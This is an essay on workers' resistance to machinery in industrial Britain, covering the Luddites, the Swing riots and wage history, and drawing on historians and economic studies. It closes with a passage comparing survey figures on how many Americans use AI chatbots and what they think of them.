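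Witnesses for the patent machines admitted that women at the single wheel had lost heavily. They disagreed with the other side about jennies, claiming that a spinner could make at least 2 shillings a day. That is 12 shillings in a six-day week, twice the other side's highest figure. They also said that in ten years the cotton trade had doubled, the number of looms had trebled and weavers' wages had risen. Each side chose the workers who suited its case. The Commons accepted the case for the machines without opposition.

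Some of the opposition came from business owners. Ogden partly blames owners of larger jennies for the attack on the water-driven machines. They had made good money spinning warp yarn until Arkwright's machines undercut them. One of them complained to drinkers in an alehouse, who resolved to destroy the water machines. But crowds also smashed large jennies, so different groups probably had different aims. Daniels suspects that the spinners' petition also represented Arkwright's rivals in the trade, since it attacked his patent as a monopoly.

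Daniels doubts that machinery was the main cause of the riots. He attributes them to distress, because war with the American colonies and then with Spain had closed export markets and work was short. He is surely right about the timing, since Arkwright's machines had been running elsewhere for years without anybody attacking them. But distress alone doesn't explain why people would break a water frame and leave a neighbour's small jenny working. It turned an existing grievance about the machines into riots, much as we would expect from Polanyi's account of change coming faster than new work.

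### Handloom weavers meet the power loom

Machine-spun yarn was cheaper, and it let weavers make cloth wholly of cotton, with hard thread from the water frame for the warp and soft thread from the jenny for the weft. For about a generation, weavers had good reason to favour mechanization, as long as it did not extend to weaving.

Edmund Cartwright built a power loom around 1787, but it worked poorly. When manufacturers in Manchester tried an improved version, their factory burned down in 1791 in suspicious circumstances. By 1811 power looms could weave coarse calico, a plain cotton cloth, at a profit. *'Engines of Mischief'*, Randall's (2006) chapter on the Luddites, describes how weavers tried and failed to negotiate limits on the looms before manufacturers in Stockport began receiving threats in February 1812.

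One of them, Thomas Garside, spun yarn and prepared warps for steam-powered weaving. In April a writer signing as "General Justice" told him that his enemies had meant to burn the factory, but that this would hurt the other masters who rented parts of the building. The writer instead gave Garside seven days to remove his dressing machines, which made warps strong enough for power looms, and promised to destroy dressing machines and steam looms, whoever owned them. He made no demand about ordinary spinning machines, although Garside was a spinner. The weavers depended on machine-spun yarn.

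The crowds were less careful than General Justice. In Stockport that April they broke manufacturers' windows and furniture, and about 3,000 people returned to one mill to destroy its looms and cut up the cloth. At Westhoughton, near Bolton, rioters burned a mill with about 170 steam looms. One firm gave up power weaving, but the weavers won no general limit on power looms.

Fourteen years later their position was much worse. The Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'* describes the weavers of east Lancashire as hard-working people who had put up with periodic poverty until they faced high food prices, low or no wages and competition from power looms all at once. They rose up in April 1826, and the unrest spread as far as Bradford. Merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale had also opposed the looms, passing resolutions against them some years before.

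### Framework knitters and their frames

Workers in the Nottinghamshire stocking trade broke machines that they knew well, so their case raises most sharply the question of whether workers opposed machines because they were new. Merchants called hosiers ran the trade, giving out work to knitters in the villages and paying them by the piece. Most knitters rented their frames and owed the rent even in weeks without work.

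Knitters traditionally made a stocking as a shaped tube. Early in the nineteenth century some hosiers began using wider frames to knit flat sheets of cloth, then cutting out stockings and sewing them up at the back. These "cut-ups", as knitters called them, took less skill to make, so hosiers could give the work to women and apprentices at lower rates. Knitters had long made pantaloons on wide frames without dispute. In December 1811 the *Nottingham Review* said that knitters were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless, looked better than they were and would ruin the trade's name. The *Nottingham Journal* and the Duke of Newcastle had both described the frames as new, but Randall sides with the *Review*.

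The first protesters, early in 1811, did the machines no lasting harm. Knitters in the village of Arnold stopped the frames that were making cut-ups by removing their jack-wires. On 11 March, after a march on Nottingham, a crowd at Arnold broke fifty frames. Two weeks later the hosiers recommended that the trade pay the old prices for properly shaped work, and the trouble died down until autumn. Then masked men forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell. They smashed his wide frames but left his standard ones alone, and they smashed his furniture in revenge for the death of one of their number.

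Knitters also believed the law was on their side. A charter from Charles II allowed only fully shaped stockings and provided for destroying frames that made fraudulent goods. A "declaration" of January 1812, signed from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", cited the charter. The knitters were asking the authorities to enforce an old rule about quality, which a general fear of machines can hardly explain.

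A less attractive part of the knitters' case was that defending the trade meant keeping women and badly trained newcomers out of it. In late November the attackers broke some frames because women worked them or because the rates were too low. The quality argument was also convenient, because although cut-ups may well have been shoddy, the knitters would have complained much less about shoddiness if the hosiers had paid full price for it.

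### The gig mill and the croppers

In 1551 Parliament banned the gig mill, a machine that brushed up the surface of woollen cloth so that workers could shear it smooth. The ban followed fierce opposition from cloth finishers, and Mokyr calls the gig mill a classic case of successful resistance. Some gig mills appeared under another name in the seventeenth century, but he thinks the authorities enforced the law until the last decades of the eighteenth.

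By then manufacturers wanted the machine, and the shearmen, whom Yorkshire people called croppers, wanted to keep the old law against it. In 1802 shearmen in Wiltshire burned hayricks, barns and mills belonging to unpopular clothiers. Shearmen and other woollen workers also put their case to Parliament, which held inquiries in 1803 and 1806. After heavy lobbying on both sides, Parliament repealed the ban in 1809. The machine had existed for at least 258 years by then, so surprise is unlikely to explain the croppers' hostility.

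The violence had some effect. According to a petition of 1816 quoted by Hobsbawm, Trowbridge in Wiltshire had no gig mills or shearing frames during the war but was now getting more of them every day. Shearmen there had delayed the machines by perhaps a dozen years. However, Mokyr notes that the woollen industry declined in the western counties, where resistance was well organized. Resistance to machinery can't have been the only reason, but a town that keeps out a machine may lose customers to one that doesn't.

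In Yorkshire, repeal cleared the way for the shearing frame, which did the croppers' main task. A few large mills installed it, and when trade slumped, small masters felt they had to follow. The croppers began breaking frames in February 1812. The next month they reached James Brook's workshop at Honley. Brook had already taken his new frame apart out of fear, and they smashed the pieces but left all his hand shears undamaged. At one Huddersfield workshop, however, they destroyed thirty pairs of shears as well as cloth.

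### The Luddites and the state's answer

By then protesters in several counties were using the name of Ned Ludd, supposedly a Nottinghamshire apprentice who flattened his frame with a hammer when told to adjust it. Newspapers spread the name, and trades with different complaints adopted it. The attacks were heaviest from March 1811 to April 1812, with scattered outbreaks until 1816.

| Region | Main workers | Main targets | Main demands |
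|---|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire and neighbouring counties, from March 1811 | Framework knitters | Wide frames making cut-ups; frames working below the agreed rate | The old prices and properly made stockings |
| West Riding of Yorkshire, from February 1812 | Croppers | Shearing frames | Removal of the frames |
| Lancashire and Cheshire, from February 1812 | Handloom weavers | Power looms and dressing machines | Removal of the looms; during food riots, cheaper food |

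Nobody knows how many Luddites there were. The *Nottingham Journal* reported nearly a hundred frames broken in one week early in 1812. In the Midlands, most raiders worked in small parties with blackened faces, posted guards at the doors and left within minutes. In Yorkshire, a hundred men attacked one workshop, answering a roll-call by number rather than by name, and about three hundred stormed a large mill near Wakefield. In Lancashire, the crowds numbered in the thousands and came in daylight.

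The letters also differ by region. Kevin Binfield, who published a collection of the Luddites' writings in 2004, noticed that the Nottinghamshire writers appealed to shared rules and looked for common ground with the "gentlemen" hosiers, while the Yorkshire writers mostly threatened. Randall's explanation is that the Nottinghamshire knitters still had a charter and hoped Parliament would act on it, whereas Parliament had just repealed the law that protected the Yorkshire croppers. Both groups faced machines or methods that cut their earnings, so machines alone cannot explain the difference in tone. One Yorkshire writer gave politics as the immediate reason for the rising, saying that the Prince Regent had kept the old ministers in office, which "left us no hopes of any Change for the better".

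Knitters also kept petitioning. In April 1812 they gathered more than 10,000 signatures in a few days for a law against fraud in their trade. A parliamentary committee heard them, but the bill came out much weakened, and the House of Lords rejected it in July.

Frame-breaking already carried up to fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony, and in February 1812 ministers proposed the death penalty instead. Lord Byron opposed them in the Lords, asking "Is there not blood enough in your penal code?", but the bill became law within weeks. Nottingham's town clerk, George Coldham, had warned that the change would backfire because his informants would not speak if their evidence might hang a man. Randall agrees that the Act did little to help prosecutors, though it and the soldiers did frighten people.

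Hobsbawm puts the number of troops sent against the Luddites at 12,000, more than Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Randall's figures for the three commands add up to nearly 13,000, and local militia may have brought the total to 35,000. Owners fortified large mills. When Luddites attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds in April 1812, he and his soldiers fired from behind stone slabs, and two attackers died of their wounds. Later that month, other men shot and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner who had fortified his mill with cannon. Most machine-breaking had stopped by the end of April, and mass hangings followed in January 1813.

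According to *Machine-Breaking in England and France*, the historian George Rudé saw the English crowd as rational because it attacked property rather than people. That holds for most of 1811, but some Luddites turned to murder, as in Horsfall's case, once the big mills were too well defended to attack. E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), thought the movement was close to revolution. Malcolm Thomis saw only a calculated campaign against machines. Randall thinks industrial, radical and revolutionary aims were all present in different mixtures. That seems the most sensible reading of letters that complain about looms, bread and the Prime Minister together.

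### Governments for and against the machine

Hobsbawm points out that when West Country weavers rioted in 1726 and 1727, the British government dismissed talk of sedition and told both sides to meet. Parliament then approved a collective agreement that gave the weavers most of what they wanted. By the 1790s, the Home Office was treating similar disputes as threats to order.

Mokyr argues that this change helps explain why Britain industrialized first. British workers resisted machines as workers elsewhere did, he says, but the government consistently sided with the innovators. In France resistance seems to have succeeded more often. The carpenters' guild long kept iron out of building. Papermakers used sabotage and arson for much of the eighteenth century to delay the Hollander, a machine that beat rags into pulp. In 1789 artisans wrecked the workshop of Jacques Sauvade, who was interested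 in making cutlery by machine. Gunsmiths fought Honoré Blanc's plan to build muskets from interchangeable parts, a method later known as the American System.

Mokyr admits that it is difficult to test how large the difference was. Resistance succeeded in most of his French cases and failed in the best-known British ones, but British workers had successes too. The Wiltshire shearmen delayed machines for years, fear of the Norwich weavers is supposed to have kept machines out of that city, and farm labourers slowed the spread of threshing machines in 1830. France was not uniformly hostile to machines either, since Napoleon's government promoted new technology aggressively. Britain was probably distinguished by how steadily its rulers supported the machines. Their support helped the machines spread, but it also gave workers good reason to believe that nobody in power would listen to them.

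### The people who bought the cloth

Buyers liked cotton long before machines made it cheap. In 1719 silk weavers from Spitalfields in London rioted against people who wore printed calicoes, and in 1721 Parliament banned wearing them. Fifty years later, Lancashire manufacturers refused to buy Arkwright's yarn, so he and his partners wove it into calico themselves. In 1774 they persuaded Parliament to lift the ban for cloth made wholly of cotton in Britain. Calicoes, which had been mostly Indian, became a Lancashire trade. The manufacturers' witnesses of 1780 said that only machine-spun warps could meet the demand.

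Ordinary people left few letters about their shopping, so we know what they chose mainly from the accounts of those who sold to them. Pedlars sold cloth door to door in villages far from any shop, often on credit, and those around Halifax claimed that customers owed them £40,000. They could take the new cottons into cottages whose owners might themselves have been spinners or weavers.

The stocking trade suggests the same thing. Hosiers kept making cut-ups even though they knew they might lose their frames for it, so people must have been buying the stockings. Perhaps the buyers couldn't tell the difference, as the knitters said, or perhaps they could and preferred to save the money. The threats that Randall prints went to hosiers, mill owners, farmers and informers, and none went to the people wearing the stockings, though the knitters' livelihood depended on them too. A knitter who cursed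 cheap stockings might well have bought a cheap cotton shirt the same week, and that would not have been odd.

### How far the documents support a fear of novelty

Hobsbawm gives two examples of workers accepting new technology that didn't threaten their position, which suggests that they didn't mainly fear novelty. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, and fought only later, over typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them. Coal miners, who were famously conservative and quick to riot, let mine owners introduce blasting with gunpowder because it didn't change the position of the men who cut the coal.

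In June 1786 two Yorkshire newspapers, the *Leeds Intelligencer* and the *Leeds Mercury*, printed a petition from "Thousands, who labour in the Cloth Manufactory", against machines for scribbling, the combing of wool before spinning. The petitioners said the machines had thrown thousands of them out of work, and that they could no longer support their families or bring up their children to the trade.

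The documents do show inertia, usually in milder forms. Mokyr quotes William Petty, who wrote in 1679 that people "will scarce be hired to make use of new practices" that nobody has tried thoroughly. Lancashire manufacturers refused Arkwright's yarn partly out of jealousy, but perhaps also out of caution. Baines says that the middle and upper classes also dreaded machinery in 1779, though for the practical reason that they paid the local tax that supported the unemployed.

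Attachment to the past is hardest to separate from self-interest in the Luddites' songs. In one verse they ask for "full fashioned work at the old fashion'd price". They surely valued the old way of working, which gave them some independence and standing. It also paid better, so a historian cannot tell whether they would have stayed attached to it without the money.

People with no stake in a machine sometimes joined the attacks. Neither of the men who died at Rawfolds worked in wool, and the dead from a battle at a Lancashire power-loom mill included two miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. They may have been supporting their neighbours, angry about the price of bread, or hostile to factories in general. Hostility to factories would be closest to a fear of novelty, but nobody recorded what they thought.

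### Whose views are missing

Nearly everyone who left a document wanted something from the reader. Magistrates wanted soldiers, and one in Bolton had paid spies who told him that 823 weavers had taken the Luddite oath. Petitioners wanted relief. People who wrote threats had good reason to exaggerate their numbers, and anyone could sign as "Ludd". A Gloucestershire mill owner received a letter with that signature demanding better pay and cheaper grain, and its author was Thomas Gardner, a fifteen-year-old employee.

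The historians also have loyalties. Baines admired the manufacturers, and Hobsbawm wanted to defend the early labour movement against people who thought it stupid. They agree on many of the facts, which is reassuring, but neither could interview the majority who did not riot or petition.

Silence is particularly hard to interpret. Hobsbawm notes that not a single Luddite was denounced in Nottinghamshire, and takes this as a sign of overwhelming public sympathy. Coldham, who opposed the Luddites, also thought they had won over almost everyone in the trade. But Ned Lud's proclamation had threatened informers with death, so a small master who recognized a masked Luddite might have kept quiet out of sympathy or fear.

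The hand spinners are a larger gap in the record. They lost their trade well before the weavers did, but most of what survives about them is other people's complaints and calculations. Ogden calls them insolent for charging high prices when weft was scarce, and says many were later glad of work preparing cotton for the jennies.

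## Statistical history: threshing machines, riots and wages

Farm labourers in southern England left almost as few documents as the hand spinners did, but court records and newspapers covered their riots of 1830 to 1832 extensively. Economists have used these sources to compare thousands of parishes, a few of which had threshing machines.

### The Swing riots

Labourers used to thresh grain by hand, beating it with a flail to knock it out of the husks. The work was slow and heavy, but it came in winter, when farms had little other work, and provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A landowner near Canterbury reckoned that threshing in the barns of his parish, which had no threshing machines, could employ at least fifteen men until May.

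Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, and they spread slowly until about 1810. Each worker could thresh about five times as much grain as before with a horse-driven machine, and about ten times as much with a water-powered one. Women and boys could run the machines.

The riots began at Elham in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Farmers received threatening letters signed by the fictional "Captain Swing". Crowds asked farmers to destroy their own threshing machines and attacked the machines if the farmers refused. By December they had attacked 514 machines. They also burned farm buildings and drove out the officials who ran poor relief. They demanded higher wages, and many farmers agreed to a minimum. The government sent troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences,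 but the authorities did not carry out most of them.

Historians have proposed many other causes for the Swing riots, including a bad harvest, revolutions in France and Belgium, discontent with the system of poor relief and competition from Irish labourers. Mokyr and two colleagues argued in 2015 that historians had greatly exaggerated workers' fear of machines in both the Luddite and the Swing riots. Caprettini and Voth replied in a 2018 policy brief, *Rage against the machines*, by asking why, in that case, the rioters had put machines at the centre of their protests.

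### Counting machines and riots

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. Nobody had kept a register of threshing machines, so they searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830. They found 549 advertisements that mentioned one, in 466 parishes. Some advertised farms for sale or to let and listed the machinery, and others came from manufacturers who named their customers. The researchers added the machines recorded in the *General Views of Agriculture*, a set of official farm surveys. Their riot data came from a database that a historical society had compiled from court records and newspapers.

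Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded threshing machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine in ten of the parishes with riots had none on record. Many of these must have had unrecorded machines, because rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and machines had been advertised in only 36 of them. Even so, labourers clearly rioted about other things too.

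Winter unemployment was also higher where machines had spread. The article gives winter rates of 7.6% in those places and 5.5% elsewhere, but its own table puts the average winter rate at 12.8%. The two figures are almost certainly the rise in unemployment between summer and winter, as an earlier version of the study describes them. Machines therefore added about two percentage points to winter unemployment and made no difference in summer. These figures may understate the harm that doubled the risk of a riot, because the unemployment records date from 1834, after rioters had destroyed many of the machines, and would not count men who still had work but earned less.

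A parish with more people might have had both more machines and more riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore controlled for population density, the share of people working in farming, the ratio of men to women, and the distance to Elham and to the nearest town with a newspaper. Each additional machine was then associated with about 0.39 more riots, compared with an average of 0.31 riots per parish. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the working paper behind the article, also counts other kinds of unrest separately from attacks on threshing machines. This matters because those attacks could happen only where there were machines. Machines were associated with more of the other unrest as well.

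### Clay soil as a natural experiment

These comparisons still don't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where labourers were already angry, or some unmeasured factor may have encouraged both machines and riots. Ideally, researchers would assign threshing machines to parishes at random. Caprettini and Voth used natural differences in soil to approximate that experiment.

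Early threshing machines were worth using only on wheat, since oats and barley were cheaper to thresh by hand. In Britain, heavy clay soil holds water and is hard to work, so farmers grew more of their wheat on lighter soil. Parishes with less clay therefore had more reason to buy machines. Soil type gave people no reason to riot in itself, so if these parishes also had more riots, the machines are the likely explanation.

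The argument fails if clay parishes differed in some other way that affected riots. The researchers found that parishes with more clay were similar to those with less in population density, spending on poor relief, kinds of work, the total share of land under cereals, and the amount of unrest before 1830.

After the usual adjustments, parishes entirely on clay had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with no clay. If the difference in machines explains the whole difference in riots, each machine caused 6.4 riots (0.218 ÷ 0.034), about sixteen times the simple estimate of 0.39.

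Part of the gap between the simple estimate and the soil estimate comes from machines that the count missed. Many parishes recorded as having no machines did have them, which makes the two groups look more alike than they were and lowers the simple estimate. The undercount probably raises the soil estimate, because the 6.4 is riots per recorded machine. If the records caught about one machine in nine, the figure per actual machine would be nearer 0.7.

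If farmers avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, a simple comparison of parishes would also understate the machines' effect on unrest. Soil avoids this problem because farmers had no control over it. Voth and Caprettini add that machines probably did the most harm in parishes that bought them because the soil suited wheat. Big wheat farms needed many labourers for the harvest, and those labourers had little income in winter except from threshing.

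Even so, 6.4 is too high to be an average for all the machines. The study recorded about 0.06 machines and 0.31 riots per parish, so at 6.4 riots each the machines would account for 0.39 riots per parish, more than took place. The margin of error is wide, at roughly 3 to 10. The poor harvest of 1830 may also have hit wheat parishes harder than others, and the similarity of earlier unrest can't rule that out. However, the working paper calculates that the result would stay statistically significant unless soil's direct effect on riots, separate from machines, made up at least about three-quarters of the total effect. It seems safe to conclude that the machines caused riots, but the number is uncertain.

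### Where machines caused less trouble

The link between machines and riots could be explained by a dislike of new things or by fear of losing winter wages. Polanyi's theory, unlike a dislike of novelty, predicts less trouble where other jobs are close by.

Caprettini and Voth divided the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. The link between machines and riots was a third as strong in the nearer half as in the more distant half. They think labourers near the towns could leave for other jobs, which supports Polanyi. But the nearer half included parishes up to 74 kilometres from a centre, a walk of two days or more. People closer to the towns may also have rioted less because they were more used to machines, not because they could find other work.

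The result for enclosure is harder to explain by familiarity. The link between machines and riots was much stronger in districts where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on common land, and enclosure ended this, leaving them more dependent on wages. Losing winter work was probably worse for a family that had already lost its cow. It is also possible that people who disliked change were angrier after two changes than after one, but this seems a less natural explanation. The researchers call both results suggestive, because there were too few parishes in each group to repeat the soil method.

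Poor relief may also have helped. In their policy brief, Caprettini and Voth reported a weaker link between machines and riots in parishes with more generous relief. Their 2020 article doesn't include this result, and they wrote there that the data were too limited to take account of discontent with the Poor Laws.

The timing also suggests that the availability of work mattered. Most of the riots were over by April 1831, and the working paper attributes much of the decline to the return of farm work in the spring. The threshing machines were just as new in April as in November, so their novelty alone can't explain why the riots ended. Soldiers and death sentences must have frightened people too, so the return of work wasn't the only cause.

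Hobsbawm thought the labourers of 1830 were the most successful machine-breakers, because threshing machines never came back on the old scale. The September 2019 revision of the working paper supports him. It compares parishes close to a broken machine with those 32 kilometres away, the average distance. The more distant parishes had 42% more advertisements for labour-saving farm machines in the two decades after the riots, and a third more inventors who took out patents in the first of those decades. The published article leaves out both findings, so they are weaker evidence than the rest. Farmers may also have stopped mentioning threshing machines in their advertisements for fear of arson.

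### Engels' pause

The Swing riots were about the winter wages of one group. Workers in general might have resented machines less if their own pay had risen as industry grew. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845), Friedrich Engels claimed that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

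Allen thinks the pause in wage growth was part of how industry grew. The new machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled from about 10% to more than 20%. Owners invested much of their profit in more machines and buildings. Around the middle of the century there was enough capital for wages to begin rising along with output. Other historians have put more weight on bad luck and bad policy, including the long war with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846.

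Economists still disagree about how much real wages rose, mostly because the prices of food, rent and clothing two centuries ago are hard to measure. Gregory Clark, the leading optimist, estimates that real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, nearly four times Allen's figure. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise at 35%. Allen argues that Clark's series is no improvement on the older ones.

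Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, kept Allen's wage series but compared it with newer estimates of output. In those estimates, output grew more slowly than Allen thought, so the gap between output growth and wage growth is smaller.

| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Real wages (1770 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100 | 100 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 |
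| 1840 | 144 | 127 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 |

Crafts also disputes that owners gained at the workers' expense. Suppose a mill pays its workers the same wage for twenty years while the price of cotton cloth halves and the price of bread stays the same. The workers can buy hardly any more than before, because they spend most of their money on food. But the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay each worker, so labour has not become cheaper for the owner. Because the prices of British manufactures fell in this way, Crafts calculates that labour's share of national income rose slightly between 1800 and 1840, from 56% to 59%, while Allen calculates that it fell to 49%. On Crafts' figures, the growing profits came out of the landlords' share.

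The dispute is important for judging whether machines made owners rich at their workers' expense, but it would have mattered less to a worker in 1820. Even on Crafts' figures, real wages had risen by only 12% in fifty years. Crafts considers this a good result because the population was growing so fast that in earlier centuries wages would have fallen by about a quarter, but a labourer would have had no way of knowing that.

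### The handloom weavers' wages

Average wages don't show how much the worst-hit workers lost. Handloom weavers in the cotton trade earned about 75 old pence a week in 1770, 276 in 1805 and 75 again in 1830 (12 pence made a shilling). Over the same period, their numbers rose from fewer than 40,000 to about 240,000. Acemoglu and Johnson compare the weavers' pay with that of cotton factory workers, most of whom worked in spinning.

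| | Handloom weavers, 1806 | Factory workers, 1806 | Handloom weavers, 1820 | Factory workers, 1820 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 184,000 | 90,000 | 240,000 | 126,000 |
| Weekly pay | 240 pence | 121 pence | 99 pence | 124 pence |

The average wage for the whole industry fell from about 200 pence to 108, though it was one of the fastest-growing trades in the world. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly earnings would buy 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers had reportedly worked four days a week in the good years, but by the 1830s they were working six days of 14 to 16 hours.

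Most of the fall in handloom weavers' wages came too early for the power loom to have caused it. In 1820 Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, and some 11,000 people worked in weaving factories, compared with 240,000 handloom weavers. The early decline more likely happened because weaving was easy to learn and the good pay had drawn in too many people. The power loom then kept wages from recovering. It wove about 5% of cotton cloth in 1815 and 95% by 1845, according to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017).

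Allen argues that the weavers' high pay helped bring in the machine that ruined them. The first commercially successful power loom, patented by William Horrocks in 1802, passed the shuttle across about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, while a good handloom weaver managed 65. The power loom was worth using only because handwoven cloth was so expensive. If weavers had earned what they did before the boom, Allen calculates, a power loom would have needed to run about twice as fast to compete, and engineers didn't reach that speed until around 1820.

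In 1812 "General Justice" wrote to Thomas Garside in Stockport, demanding that he remove his dressing machines, and Allen's figures help explain why. A standard piece of cloth cost 300 pence to make by hand. Allen estimates that it would have cost about 320 on Horrocks' loom without a dressing machine and slightly less than 300 with one. The letter writer had objected to the machine that made power weaving cheaper than hand weaving, at a time when power looms had taken very little of the weavers' work. Someone who simply hated new machines would have been unlikely to single out that one.

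The strongest evidence of inertia among handloom weavers is that their number hardly fell until the 1830s, although by 1820 a factory worker earned about a quarter more. The historian David Landes put this down to obstinacy, since weavers were unwilling to give up their independence for factory discipline. E. P. Thompson described the home life they would have lost, in which the whole family worked around the loom, ate when it chose, and could talk or sing, while a man who went into the mill became a "hand".

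Acemoglu and Johnson accept that this was part of the reason, but think the weavers had few other jobs to go to. Factories grew too slowly to take in hundreds of thousands of weavers, and they mostly hired women and children. When factory work expanded, weavers did leave, and by 1850 only 43,000 handloom weavers remained. Preferring to work at home for less money is also a reasonable choice. It is inertia only if the weavers would have been happier in the mill, and we can't know that.

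### Ricardo's change of mind

In 1819 David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, in which he wrote that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to them.

Ricardo explained why with an example. A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for wages. Each year the workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000. The capitalist spends £2,000 of this as profit and uses the other £13,000 for the next year's wages. One year he has half of the workers build a machine instead.

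| | Necessaries produced | Spent by the capitalist | Left to pay workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | £15,000 | £2,000 | £13,000 |
| Year of building the machine | £7,500 (and a machine worth £7,500) | £2,000 | £5,500 |

The capitalist is as rich as before, but he can now employ only about 42 workers for every 100 he had. With the machine, they need to produce only £7,500 a year to maintain his £2,000 profit, so he has no reason to regret using it. The country produces less in total, and more than half of his workers have lost their income.

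The result depends on how the capitalist pays for the machine. If he had saved for it by spending less on himself, he would still have had £13,000 for wages. Ricardo may also have expected higher productivity to increase saving and, eventually, jobs. Still, the example shows that a machine can be profitable and hurt workers at the same time, which Ricardo had previously denied.

Acemoglu and Johnson think events changed Ricardo's mind. He had heard a similar argument from the economist John Barton by 1817 and rejected it. He entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee that heard how little many workers earned. That August, soldiers broke up a demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people in Manchester, many of them distressed weavers, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Acemoglu and Johnson admit that nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind, so their explanation is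 plausible but unproven.

They put his argument in modern terms. An employer will pay a new worker no more than that worker adds to production, whatever the average worker produces. Suppose ten weavers each make ten pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would make ten more. The employer would pay the eleventh up to the value of ten pieces. Now suppose power looms let two people make 200 pieces. The average is 100 pieces each, but if every loom already has an attendant, another worker might add only two. Average output has risen tenfold, but the most the employer would pay another worker has fallen by four-fifths.

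Acemoglu and Johnson combine this with Thompson's point about power. Workers in early nineteenth-century Britain were in a weak position to bargain. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, the law barred workers from joining together to ask for higher pay, and mill owners had an understanding not to hire people who had left another local mill.

### What eased the conflict

Spinners rioted in 1779, but according to the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, workers made no further attempts to stop spinning machines. The Hammonds thought this was because growing trade soon gave displaced spinners other work, much of it in weaving. Weavers later had no such trade to move into. The two groups lived in the same county and faced similar machines about a generation apart, so their different prospects explain their responses better than any difference in their attitude to change.

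New kinds of work eventually appeared. Railways needed labour from the 1830s, and after 1850 manufacturers hired more people for design, repair and clerical jobs. Crafts notes that lower-middle-class families had already grown from 9% of all families in 1798 to 15% in 1846. Acemoglu and Johnson also credit trade unions and the extension of the vote.

These changes overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The timing suggests that jobs came first. Crafts finds that real wages grew by about 1% a year between 1830 and 1860, slightly faster than output per worker. Most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867. Some economists think the Swing riots helped the Reform Act of 1832 through Parliament, but that Act mainly gave the vote to men of some property, and probably none of the labourers who had broken threshing machines benefited.

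In the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020), Voth compares the riots to a wildfire. He says somebody will always throw a match, so the useful question is why the forest was dry. By the 1850s, wages were rising and towns were hiring. New machines mostly spread without riots, and people rarely broke them, even if some still disliked change.

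## Surveys: what people say about using, trusting and fearing AI

Historians have to infer what handloom weavers thought of the power loom from letters, riots and wages, because nobody surveyed a representative sample of them. Pollsters ask people about AI directly, many times a year and in dozens of countries. Their figures often seem to conflict, mainly because they cover separate questions: whether people use a chatbot, believe its answers, trust the company that runs it, and expect AI to be good for the country.

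### Who counts as a user

Gottfried and colleagues reported for Pew that chatbot use rose from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. The actual rise may be slightly larger, because in 2024 Pew asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which would include anyone who had tried one once and given up. Use of ChatGPT alone rose from 18% of adults in 2023 to 44%.

Other pollsters report much higher totals. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults in which 72% had used at least one major AI tool. Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025) reports a Gallup and Telescope poll in which 99% had used a product containing AI, such as a navigation app, in the past week. Nearly two-thirds of people didn't realize they were using AI.

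| Survey of American adults | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Telescope, in Axios | Any product containing AI, in the past week | 99% |
| Rutgers | Having used a major AI tool | 72% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Reading AI summaries above search results | 60% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using chatbots | 49% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Using chatbots daily | 24% |

Someone who follows a map app without knowing it contains AI isn't overcoming any distrust, so the 99% figure does little to explain why people use a technology they worry about. Chatbots are a better test because people open them on purpose.

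The Rutgers figure may also be high because the respondents were volunteers recruited through an online market research firm. The researchers adjusted the results to match the population in age, education, region and several other traits, but that can't correct for traits they didn't measure. People who sign up for online surveys are probably more at ease with new software than others of the same age and education. Pew recruits its panel at random and interviews some members by telephone, yet the two surveys found similar rates of daily use, 27% for Rutgers and 24% for Pew.

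Most chatbot users think chatbots help their productivity. In a Pew survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, that is about 60% of users who see a benefit and 10% who see harm. The gap was smaller for creativity, which 21% of adults said chatbots helped and 11% said they hurt. Few thought chatbots did much for their happiness or relationships.

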